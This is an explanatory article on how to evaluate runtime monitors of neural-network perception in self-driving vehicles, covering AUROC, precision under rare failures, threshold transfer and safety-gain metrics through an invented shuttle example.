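# Measuring how much safety a runtime perception monitor adds

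## What a perception monitor does and how AUROC scores it

A runtime perception monitor is a component of a self-driving vehicle or robot that checks, during operation, whether the machine can rely on its own perception. Perception is the step that turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead or a free lane on the left. This step is usually done by a deep neural network, which learns from example images rather than hand-written rules. If the monitor finds the perception output unreliable, it raises an alarm that triggers a fallback, a cautious behavior such as braking to a stop.

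Engineers add monitors because they cannot remove all perception errors before the vehicle drives. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a learned model has no full specification to test against, that nobody can easily trace how it reached an output, and that the range of possible images is too large to cover. Networks are also often confident when they are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

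### From the sensor to the brakes

A frame is one sensor reading together with the perception output computed from it. Suppose a small shuttle bus takes a camera image of a pedestrian in a heavy winter coat stepping off the kerb, and its pedestrian detector, trained on summer images, detects nobody. The planning software uses the detector's output, not the image, so it keeps the bus at the same speed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of such a system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Here the error arises in understanding, and deciding and acting then work as designed, but from incorrect input. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) makes the same point formally: a controller that is safe under perfect perception is not guaranteed to be safe once its input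 comes from a neural network that makes errors.

The monitor runs beside the detector. It takes in the image, the network's internal values, the network's output or a reading from a second sensor, and computes one number for the frame, the monitor score. A high score means that the output looks unreliable. (Many papers use a confidence score instead, which runs the other way.) Three kinds of score are common:

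- Model uncertainty: the score measures how unsure the network is of its own output, for example by running it several times with random parts switched off and comparing the answers.
- Unfamiliarity of the input: the score measures how far the image lies from the training data, for example by how badly a second network, which learned to compress and rebuild training images, rebuilds this one.
- Plausibility checks: the score measures how far the output conflicts with earlier frames, with other sensors or with known rules, as when an object flickers in and out of existence or a laser scanner picks up something solid where the detector has found empty road.

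Other papers group monitors differently. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) puts monitors that learn from the perception model's past failures in a separate category. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the agreed operating conditions (weather, place, time of day), monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, and monitors that look for misbehavior of the model itself. The choice of monitor matters for the pedestrian in the coat, because an uncertainty score may stay low if the network is confidently wrong, while a laser scanner would still detect a solid object at the kerb. What follows applies to all of these monitors, because each outputs a number.

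The monitor turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. It raises an alarm when s ≥ t, where s is the frame's score and t is the threshold. Someone has to choose t, and a lower value catches more bad frames but also stops the vehicle unnecessarily more often. A monitor that alarms on every frame prevents every collision, but only because the vehicle never moves. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* excludes "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution for this reason. It says a correction should interfere as little as possible with normal driving, though it notes that interference is not straightforward to measure.

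A monitor's alarm improves safety only if it triggers a fallback. The most direct fallback is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the faulty component, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that such a controller is hard to build for camera-based vehicles because it also has to locate objects. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) tries to get around this with a second perception path that uses no AI. More often, the fallback is to hand control to a human driver or brake hard. Both are risky, because a driver may need more time than the situation allows, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

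A monitor can correctly detect a danger and still not prevent a collision, because the vehicle must also carry out the fallback. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows a driving test in which animals cross the road and a conventional rule-based safety check requests braking. The software scores the ordinary driving plan above the braking proposal, so the vehicle drives on and brakes too late to avoid the collisions. The paper's own system enforces the stop and avoids them. This is one encounter, selected to show that system at its best, so it is evidence that this failure can happen, but not of how often.

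### Open loop and closed loop

One of the two ways to test a perception monitor is open-loop evaluation, in which engineers run the monitor on recorded data. The monitor scores each frame, and the engineers compare its alarms with labels that mark the bad frames. An alarm cannot change the recording, so if the monitor raises one on the third frame of a failure, the fourth and fifth frames still follow and count in the result.

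In closed-loop evaluation, the system runs in simulation or on a test track, and the alarm and fallback change what happens next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes the loop as a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the vehicle's dynamics, which determine what the sensor picks up next. If the shuttle brakes at the third frame, the later frames of the recording never occur. The shuttle approaches the pedestrian more slowly, takes different pictures, and may detect her after all. It may also stop unexpectedly in front of a following car.

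Open-loop tests are much cheaper, and anyone with the same recordings can repeat them. But they can make a system look safer than it is. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and others in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline tests had missed. AUROC, the most common metric for comparing monitors, comes from open-loop tests.

### TPR, FPR and the ROC curve

Suppose that every recorded frame has a label, good or bad. Two rates then describe a monitor at a given threshold:

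- True-positive rate (TPR): the share of bad frames on which the monitor alarms.
- False-positive rate (FPR): the share of good frames on which the monitor alarms.

Each rate has its own denominator. The TPR involves only the bad frames and the FPR only the good ones.

The table shows six invented frames, three bad and three good, in order of monitor score. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold equals the score in that row, so the monitor alarms on that frame and every frame above it.

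| Frame | Monitor score | Perception output | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | bad | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | bad | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | good | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.4 | bad | 1 | 1/3 |
| E | 0.3 | good | 1 | 2/3 |
| F | 0.1 | good | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point per threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor never alarms, and ends at the top right, where it always does. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because the monitor can catch most bad frames at thresholds where it alarms on few good ones.

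AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve rises to 2/3 while the FPR is still 0, stays flat until the FPR reaches 1/3, then rises to 1 and stays there. The area is 1/3 × 2/3 for the first third of the width plus 2/3 × 1 for the rest, for a total of 8/9, or about 0.89.

Counting pairs of frames gives the same number and is easier to interpret. Pairing each bad frame with each good one makes nine pairs. Frames A and B both score higher than C, E and F, while D scores higher than E and F but lower than C, so the bad frame has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs. AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. A monitor that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that scores every bad frame above every good frame gets 1.

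AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all six scores would leave it at 8/9, so the AUROC doesn't indicate whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% or a 2% chance of error.

### Why AUROC became the standard

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to define standard tasks and metrics for detecting a network's errors and unfamiliar inputs, and they explained why they did not simply use accuracy. If nearly all outputs are good, a detector that never raises an alarm is nearly always right. Measuring accuracy also requires choosing an alarm threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which a researcher working on image classifiers in general cannot know. AUROC doesn't require this choice because it summarizes performance across all thresholds.

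AUROC also suited their scores. Their baseline used the probability that a network gives to its own chosen answer. Taken literally, that probability is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. On handwritten digits, wrong answers still had an average probability of 86%. But right answers mostly had higher probabilities, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 97%. On two harder collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was 93% and 87%.

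The practice spread quickly. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) uses AUROC for the same reason, that choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, and *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) lists it among the "established metrics" for the task. Many of these papers also report the FPR at 95% TPR, which depends on which class is called positive. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), "positive" means a familiar image, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image accepted as familiar. The table above treats bad frames as the positives, so the same error is a miss. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score changes sign along with the labels.

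Another advantage of AUROC is that it does not change with the share of bad frames. If we copy each good frame in the table 1,000 times, we have 3 bad frames and 3,000 good ones, which make 9,000 pairs. The bad frame has the higher score in 8,000 of them, so AUROC is still 8/9. This is convenient because failures are rare on the road and researchers have to collect them on purpose, so a test set nearly always contains a far larger share of them than real driving does. The number of false alarms, however, does change with the share of bad frames. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and reported a second metric for that reason.

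The invariance holds only if the good frames and the bad frames each stay the same in kind, as they do in the copying example. Researchers were already disputing how much this condition limits ROC analysis by the time of *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett, 2005). Webb and Ting held that the method cannot handle certain changes in the mix of classes, and Fawcett's paper was a reply to them.

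*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on a driving model and counted a heading disagreement of more than 10 degrees as a failure. Such failures are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795, even though it contains no information about whether the model is working properly. Within sharply curved stretches, where most of the failures occurred, every monitor did little better than chance. The high overall scores came largely from telling turns from straight driving.

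Leaving out the threshold also has a drawback, because a vehicle on the road must use one. Two monitors with the same AUROC of 0.99 can behave very differently once a threshold is set. One might catch 99% of bad frames with no false alarms, but miss the last 1% until it alarms on every frame. Another might catch no bad frames until it alarms on 1% of good frames, and then catch them all. If the shuttle's passengers can tolerate alarms on at most 0.5% of good frames, the first monitor can still catch 99% of bad frames, but the second can't catch any.

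### A shuttle with invented numbers

A single example of a shuttle bus shows how such differences affect the number of collisions and needless stops. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 10 m/s (36 km/h, 22.4 mph) |
| Frames processed | 10 a second, 36,000 an hour |
| Hazard episodes | one per 100 hours of driving |
| Length of a hazard episode | 25 frames |
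| AUROC of the monitor | 0.99 |
| TPR at the chosen threshold | 80% |
| FPR at the chosen threshold | 1% |

A hazard episode is a run of frames in which a perception failure leads to a collision or other harm unless something intervenes. At 10 frames a second, 25 frames last 2.5 seconds. The shuttle, moving at constant speed, covers 25 metres in that time, or one metre per frame.

The monitor's three figures are consistent with each other. If the scores of good and bad frames each follow a bell curve of the same width, a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1% implies an AUROC of 0.987. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate an AUROC of 0.90 or higher as excellent, which would include this monitor, though they call their scale debatable and imprecise.

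The shuttle's passengers would want to know how many collisions the monitor prevents and how often it stops the shuttle for no reason. Without a monitor, the shuttle has one collision or comparable accident for every 100 hours on the road. A TPR of 80% does not mean that the monitor prevents 80% of these accidents, because it may alarm on 20 of the 25 frames in an episode and still start too late for the brakes to help. Every alarm on a good frame can also cause a needless stop.

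## Why a high AUROC can go with useless alarms

In 100 hours on the road, the shuttle processes 3.6 million frames. One hazard episode happens in that time, so 25 of the frames are bad. With a TPR of 80%, the monitor alarms on 20 of them. With an FPR of 1%, it also alarms on about 36,000 good frames. Only about one in 1,800 of the frames it alarms on is bad, even though its AUROC is 0.99.

Alarmed frames often come in runs, and each run stops the shuttle only once, so there would be fewer than 36,000 needless stops. But the monitor would still raise a false alarm on one frame every ten seconds on average, and passengers would soon ask for it to be removed.

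### Failures are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. It depends on the TPR, the FPR and the share of all frames that are bad, written π:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges this formula to find how good a detector has to be. The paper is about tools that courts use to predict violent re-offending, but the algebra applies to any detector. For at least half of all alarms to be right, TPR/FPR must be at least (1 − π)/π. If one case in 100 is positive, this minimum is 99, and Pollanen estimates that the court tools reach 2 to 6. The shuttle's monitor reaches 80, but it would need about 144,000 because only one frame in 144,000 is bad. At a TPR of 80%, that means an FPR of about 0.00056%, or 20 frames with false alarms in 100 hours instead of 36,000.

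AUROC would hardly change. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the first section, cutting the FPR by a factor of 1,800 at the same TPR raises AUROC only from 0.987 to 0.9999. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Pollanen shows that rescaling them without changing their order leaves the ratio available at each threshold unchanged.

When researchers expect positives to be rare, they often use the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR) over all thresholds. Precision is closer to what the passengers care about, but it depends on how many bad frames the test set contains. The table applies the formula to the shuttle's monitor.

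| Share of bad frames | Precision at TPR 80%, FPR 1% |
|---|---|
| 50%, a balanced test set | 99% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1 in 144,000, the shuttle on the road | 0.06% |

A team that collects failures on purpose will therefore get a precision-recall curve that greatly overstates the monitor's precision on the road. The team can correct the curve with the formula only if it knows π. The area under the curve, AUPRC, has the same weakness. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports that when detectors are given random scores, their AUPRC roughly follows the share of anomalies. Random scores can therefore produce an AUPRC of 0.90 on a benchmark where 90% of the test images are anomalies.

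McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not inherently the better measure when positives are rare. They found 424 papers that claim it is, 167 of them without any citation. They analyse what happens when a good frame ranked directly above a bad one is swapped with it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. Whether that emphasis on the top is useful depends on how much harm false alarms do, not on how rare failures are. A vehicle that can tolerate very few false alarms depends on the top of the ranking, so AUPRC is a reasonable choice for its monitor, though not for the reason papers usually give.

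AUPRC still averages over all levels of recall, including ones where nearly every alarm is false. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC in favour of the highest recall a detector can reach while the share of its detections that are false stays under a set bound. This measure is closer to the shuttle's problem, but it depends on π too. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, also warns that neither AUROC nor AUPRC reflects the workload that false alarms create.

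Rare failures also make AUROC hard to measure. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of AUROC is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the number of cases in the smaller class. That is 0.041 for 150 bad frames and 0.1 for the shuttle's 25. The rule assumes the worst case, an AUROC of 0.5. If the true AUROC is 0.99, the same reasoning gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the 25 frames, which is still larger than the gap between 0.987 and 0.9999. Those frames also come from one episode and look much alike, so they carry less information than 25 separate failures would.

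In simulations by Hermary and colleagues, random scores had an average AUROC of 0.5 at every class ratio, but the lucky runs averaged about 0.75 at the most extreme ratios. One would expect this from a test set with a single anomaly, because a random ranking can place it anywhere. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) suggests at least 50 cases in each class, depending on the precision one wants. At one episode per 100 hours, the shuttle would need 5,000 hours to accumulate 50 separate failures.

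### Most thresholds are of no use to a vehicle

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. Half of that range is above 0.5, where the shuttle's monitor would raise false alarms on more than five frames a second.

Suppose two monitors, X and Y, each have an ROC curve made of two straight lines, one from the bottom left to a bend and one from the bend to the top right. X's curve bends at a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.01, and Y's at a TPR of 0.89 and an FPR of 0.20. The area under such a curve is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, with both rates taken at the bend, so both monitors have an AUROC of 0.845. At an FPR of 1%, however, X catches 70% of bad frames and Y only 4.5%.

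The curves cross at an FPR of about 17%, and above that Y is better. At an FPR of 20%, Y catches 89% of bad frames and X catches 76%. But that rate means false alarms on two frames a second, so the shuttle could never use Y's advantage.

ROC curves also cross in real data. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) shows that the order of three imaging markers for prostate cancer in the middle of the plot reverses further out. In driving, *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.594 for one of its baselines, an outlier detector. That is better than chance, but at an FPR of 1% the detector caught 1.0% of anomalies, no more than random alarms would.

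Some statisticians object to how AUROC averages over thresholds. Any such average implicitly weights the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls the area under the curve "fundamentally incoherent" because this weighting changes from one classifier to the next. The paper's alternative, the H measure, fixes the weighting in advance, but someone then has to decide how much worse one error could plausibly be than the other, which AUROC was meant to avoid.

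A simpler fix is to look at only part of the curve. The table lists the common ways to do this for X and Y.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| TPR at 1% FPR (higher is better) | 70% | 4.5% |
| Partial AUROC from 0 to 1% FPR (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| FPR at 95% TPR, bad frames as positives (lower is better) | 84% | 64% |
| FPR at 95% TPR, good frames as positives (lower is better) | 29% | 78% |

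The TPR at a fixed low FPR is the most direct of these. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that medical screening needs a very low FPR, while a diagnostic test for a fatal disease may allow a somewhat higher one. Papers usually choose an FPR of 1% or 5%, which is too high for the shuttle. Even at 1%, only one in 1,800 of its alarmed frames is right.

Measuring at an FPR of 0.00056% takes a lot of driving, because at that rate the monitor alarms on one good frame in 180,000, or about once every five hours. With 10,000 good frames, the smallest nonzero FPR a test set can measure is 0.01%. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) illustrates the sample sizes involved. It pairs 20 positives with 20 million negatives to simulate a positive rate of one in a million. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End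 Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a version of the measure for whole alarm events to compare driving monitors at equal false alarms per minute.

Whether the FPR at 95% TPR favors X or Y depends on whether good or bad frames are the positives. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in well-known papers, some of which don't state which one they use. If bad frames are the positives, the threshold is so low that X and Y both alarm on most good frames. If good frames are the positives, as in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), the measure is more useful, but the monitor still alarms on 5% of good frames, which for the shuttle is 1,800 frames an hour.

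Partial AUROC still averages the TPR, but over a narrower range of FPRs. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) divides the area between two chosen FPRs by the distance between them, which gives the average TPR over that range. A limit on the FPR alone still includes thresholds where the TPR is too low to be useful, so *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) adds a minimum TPR. Neither version solves the shuttle's problem, because 99% of the range from 0 to 1% lies above 0.01%, and the average is therefore almost no guide to the TPR at the FPRs the shuttle needs.

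### The threshold has to be fixed in advance

All these measures let the researcher choose the threshold after seeing the test frames' scores. On the road, someone has to choose it beforehand, so it matters whether the threshold transfers, meaning that it gives about the same TPR and FPR on new data. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that researchers often just assume that the FPR transfers.

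Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how wrong the assumption can be. He set thresholds on training data so that detectors would alarm on 10% of familiar inputs, but they alarmed on 19.4% of new familiar inputs. Across network families, the actual rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the intended rate. When he set the threshold on held-out data of the same kind as the test data, the rate was 10.0%. The same increase would raise the shuttle's false alarms from 36,000 frames to about 70,000. An AUROC computed on the new data would not reveal this increase, because AUROC does not depend on the chosen threshold.

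Balachandran's remedy adjusts the threshold using unlabeled incoming data. It kept the FPR within the limit in all 1,695 drift cases he tested, but retained a median of only 67% of the TPR that an ideal threshold would have given. He also proves that some loss is unavoidable. If the shuttle's scores rise in the first week of snow, the cause may be more perception failures or just more snow, and without labels no method can always tell which. The study is a single-author preprint that used images, text and documents rather than driving data, so the direction of the effect is a better guide than its size.

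Sometimes the ranking fails along with the threshold. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built detectors from normal surveillance footage in one dataset and tested them on others. The average AUROC fell from 0.704 on the original dataset to 0.499 on the others, which is no better than chance. At thresholds that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the median number of frames falsely flagged rose from about 26,400 to 32,500 an hour, at ten frames a second. The detectors were deliberately simple and 0.704 is already a poor score, so a better monitor may not fail in the same way.

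Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried to measure how much room a detector leaves for a badly placed threshold. They plot the FPR and the miss rate (1 − TPR) against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under FPR curve + area under miss-rate curve) / 2

AUTC stands for area under the threshold curve, and lower is better. It is 0 if every good frame scores 0 and every bad frame scores 1, and 0.5 for random scores. The paper compares nine hypothetical detectors, and the one with the worst AUTC has an AUROC above 95%. Its scores for good and bad frames are so close together that a small shift in the threshold would cause many misses or many false alarms.

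The area under the FPR curve equals the average score of the good frames, and the area under the miss-rate curve equals 1 minus the average score of the bad ones. AUTC therefore depends only on the gap between the two averages. In the six-frame example from the first section, the averages are 1/3 and 2/3, so AUTC is 0.33. Halving all six scores worsens AUTC to 0.42, although halving the threshold as well would leave every alarm unchanged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling changes the result and that AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight. The gap also gives little information about the few good frames with the highest scores, which determine whether the FPR is 1% or 0.001%.

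Their experiments with real detectors support fixing the threshold more strongly than they support AUTC. They took two detectors trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and set each threshold so that 5% of familiar images raised an alarm. One detector, ODIN, then missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images in tinyImageNet but 50.9% of those in SVHN, a set of house numbers. The other, SNGP, missed 14.1% in tinyImageNet and 5.0% in SVHN. When they instead chose the threshold using a separate set of unfamiliar images, ODIN's misses on SVHN fell to 17.0%, but its FPR rose to 19.6%.

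On tinyImageNet, SNGP had the better AUTC (0.26 against 0.34), while ODIN had the better AUROC (0.991 against 0.974). At the same FPR, ODIN was the better detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wide gap between scores makes detection more robust in practice. It is easier to accept their other advice, which is to fix the threshold without using the final test sets, keep it the same for all of them, and report both error rates.

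### Where AUROC is still useful

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that studies of failure monitors still frequently report AUROC. There is a good argument for this early in development. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models outside any particular deployment, where, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, nobody can yet weigh misses against false alarms. Without those weights, there is no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another, and AUROC counts all such corrections equally. McDermott and colleagues also address the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare. They reply that a measure used for comparison needs to reward the right improvements, and that its absolute level doesn't matter.

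A team with 20 candidate scores and one set of recordings can use AUROC to discard the scores that barely separate good frames from bad, even if it has not yet chosen a fallback or a tolerable number of stops. But the recordings can distort AUROC. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, correcting for episode length cut one monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

McDermott and colleagues also prefer AUROC to AUPRC where misses do far more harm than false alarms, as in cancer screening. A missed pedestrian is worse than a needless stop, but a shuttle differs from a clinic, which can lower its threshold and send the extra patients for a second test. A shuttle that lowers its threshold just stops more often. Once the team knows roughly how many stops its passengers will accept, AUROC is no longer the natural choice. The team should keep the full ROC curves from the early comparison, because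 a shortlist based on AUROC alone could drop X in favor of a monitor like Y that scored 0.85.

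## Which errors the monitor is asked to catch

Every measure in the last section needs frames that someone has labeled good or bad. In the shuttle example, only the frames of a hazard episode count as bad, but many papers on monitors use a broader label. The choice matters because the same alarms can look useful under one label and useless under another. Researchers use three labels for a bad frame:

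- Unfamiliar input: the image differs from the perception model's training data.
- Wrong output: the model's output does not match reality.
- Harmful error: the output is wrong, and the vehicle's response to it leads to a collision or other harm unless something intervenes.

A frame can meet one of these conditions without the next. If the shuttle's detector, trained on summer images, finds the pedestrian in the winter coat, the input is unfamiliar but the output is right. If it misses a man walking along the pavement, the output is wrong, but the shuttle would have driven past him anyway. If it misses a woman stepping off the kerb, the error is harmful. The detector can also make this harmful error on a familiar input, such as a woman in summer clothes.

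Suppose a recording contains ten missed pedestrians, nine on the pavement and one in the shuttle's path. A monitor that alarms only on the nine on the pavement has a TPR of 90% if every wrong output counts as bad (the error label) and 0% if only harmful errors do (the hazard label). A monitor that alarms only on the pedestrian in the shuttle's path has a TPR of 10% under the error label and 100% under the hazard label.

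### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors tests how well they detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting these inputs is only a substitute for the real task of catching wrong outputs.

They argue for labelling errors rather than unfamiliar inputs partly because nobody can say where unfamiliarity begins. Their network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but as they brightened the images in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. Any of these steps could serve as the boundary. Errors are easier to define, because a classifier's answer either matches the true class or doesn't.

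Even if the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs were sharp, a monitor that detected unfamiliar inputs perfectly would still reject unfamiliar images that the network gets right and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong. To measure this effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by raising an alarm for every image labelled unfamiliar. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine showed new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three had adversarial changes, small alterations designed to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

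When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's wrong outputs. The median was lower for altered and adversarial images. The detector's precision was 100% for new kinds of object, because the network cannot correctly classify objects from a class it was not trained on. Precision was lower for the other sets because the network still classified many of those images correctly.

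These figures depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half the test images show new objects, a perfect unfamiliarity detector catches 94% of the wrong outputs. If one image in 100 shows a new object, the detector catches 14%, because most errors then occur on familiar images. A shuttle on its usual route probably rarely meets new kinds of object, so the two labels may differ more on the road than they did in this experiment.

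The label also changed which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, raises an alarm when the network's internal values leave the range they had on training images. It had clearly the highest TPR for wrong outputs, but not for unfamiliar inputs. For each monitor that needs a threshold, they used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and TPR. They left open how to choose a threshold in practice.

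Thinking in terms of errors also led them to an easy improvement. Monitors like Outside-the-Box usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they removed misclassified images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average TPR rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision stayed at about 0.68. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, also uses the error label and notes that training data often contain misclassified samples.

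Switching from unfamiliarity to errors takes little work. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the test images stay the same and only the good and bad labels change. Outside classification, however, someone has to decide how large an error must be to count, since a predicted steering angle, for example, is always slightly off. For an object detector, researchers usually accept a predicted box if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the area the two boxes cover together. Dario and colleagues require 70% for airport runways, so they count a box with 60% overlap as an error even though the usual rule would accept it.

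The term "out-of-model-scope" can also mislead because papers use it differently. Guérin and colleagues use it for the detection of wrong outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's output normally relies. This failure may indicate an error, but the output can still be correct.

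### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Missing a pedestrian on the pavement still gets the same error label as missing one in the road. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that can distinguish the two. They compare what happens after a frame in three cases: with the monitor, without it, and with perfect perception.

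At each time step, the vehicle and its surroundings are in some state, and that state earns two rewards. The safety reward is high in normal driving and very low in a collision. The mission reward measures progress, for example whether the vehicle is moving. The safety return of a frame at time t is the sum of the safety rewards r at all later steps, up to the end of the run at time T:

safety return = r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T)

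The mission return is the same sum with mission rewards. Both returns depend on how the vehicle reacts to the perception output and to any alarm. The three measures are averages over all the frames the vehicle may meet, weighted by how likely each one is:

safety gain = average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety return with perfect perception − safety return with the monitor)

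availability cost = average of (mission return without the monitor − mission return with it)

Adding safety gain and residual hazard cancels out the return with the monitor and leaves the difference in return between perfect and unmonitored perception. This difference is the total hazard that perception errors cause, so it is the same for every monitor tested with the same perception model on the same data.

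Nobody can compute these averages exactly, because that would require a complete model of the world. Guerin and colleagues replace them with averages over a labeled test set and approximate the returns. The simplest approximation gives each frame a return of 0 or 1:

| Perception output | Alarm | Safety return | Mission return |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | no | 0 | 1 |
| wrong | yes | 1 | 1 |
| right | no | 1 | 1 |
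| right | yes | 1 | 0 |

Without a monitor, every bad frame has a safety return of 0. An alarm raises it to 1, so safety gain is the share of all frames that are bad and get an alarm. Residual hazard is the share that are bad and get none, and availability cost is the share that are good and get an alarm. With π as the share of bad frames:

safety gain = π × TPR

residual hazard = π × (1 − TPR)

availability cost = (1 − π) × FPR

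For the shuttle, π is one in 144,000, so safety gain is 0.0000056, residual hazard is 0.0000014 and availability cost is 0.01. These are the last section's counts of caught frames, missed frames and false alarms, divided by all 3.6 million frames. Unlike AUROC, these measures depend on how rare failures are. But safety gain and availability cost have different units, so subtracting one from the other requires deciding how many needless stops are worth one prevented collision.

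In this simple form, the measures add little beyond TPR, FPR and π. They also share the error label's weakness of giving the same weight to misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 and misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. The simple form assumes that an alarm on a bad frame always removes the danger and a false alarm never creates any. The general formulas work without either assumption. Selective risk, which measures the errors left among accepted outputs, can weight errors by severity, but Guerin and colleagues point out that it cannot represent the harm caused by false alarms.

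### Three experiments, each scored in two ways

Guerin and colleagues tested monitors on three tasks and scored each test under two definitions of the returns. The first task was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, some with altered lighting. Two monitors learned what normal images look like, one from the classifier's internal values and the other from those of an autoencoder, a separate network that learned to compress and rebuild images.

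When the monitors were scored on detecting altered lighting, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher safety gain than the classifier monitor. When they were scored on detecting wrong outputs, its safety gain was still higher (0.184 against 0.074), but so was its availability cost (0.304 against 0.154). Dividing safety gain by the share of wrong outputs, and availability cost by the share of right ones, gives the alarm rates. The autoencoder monitor alarmed on 57% of wrong outputs and 45% of right ones, while the classifier monitor alarmed on 23% of both, so it detected errors no better than random alarms would.

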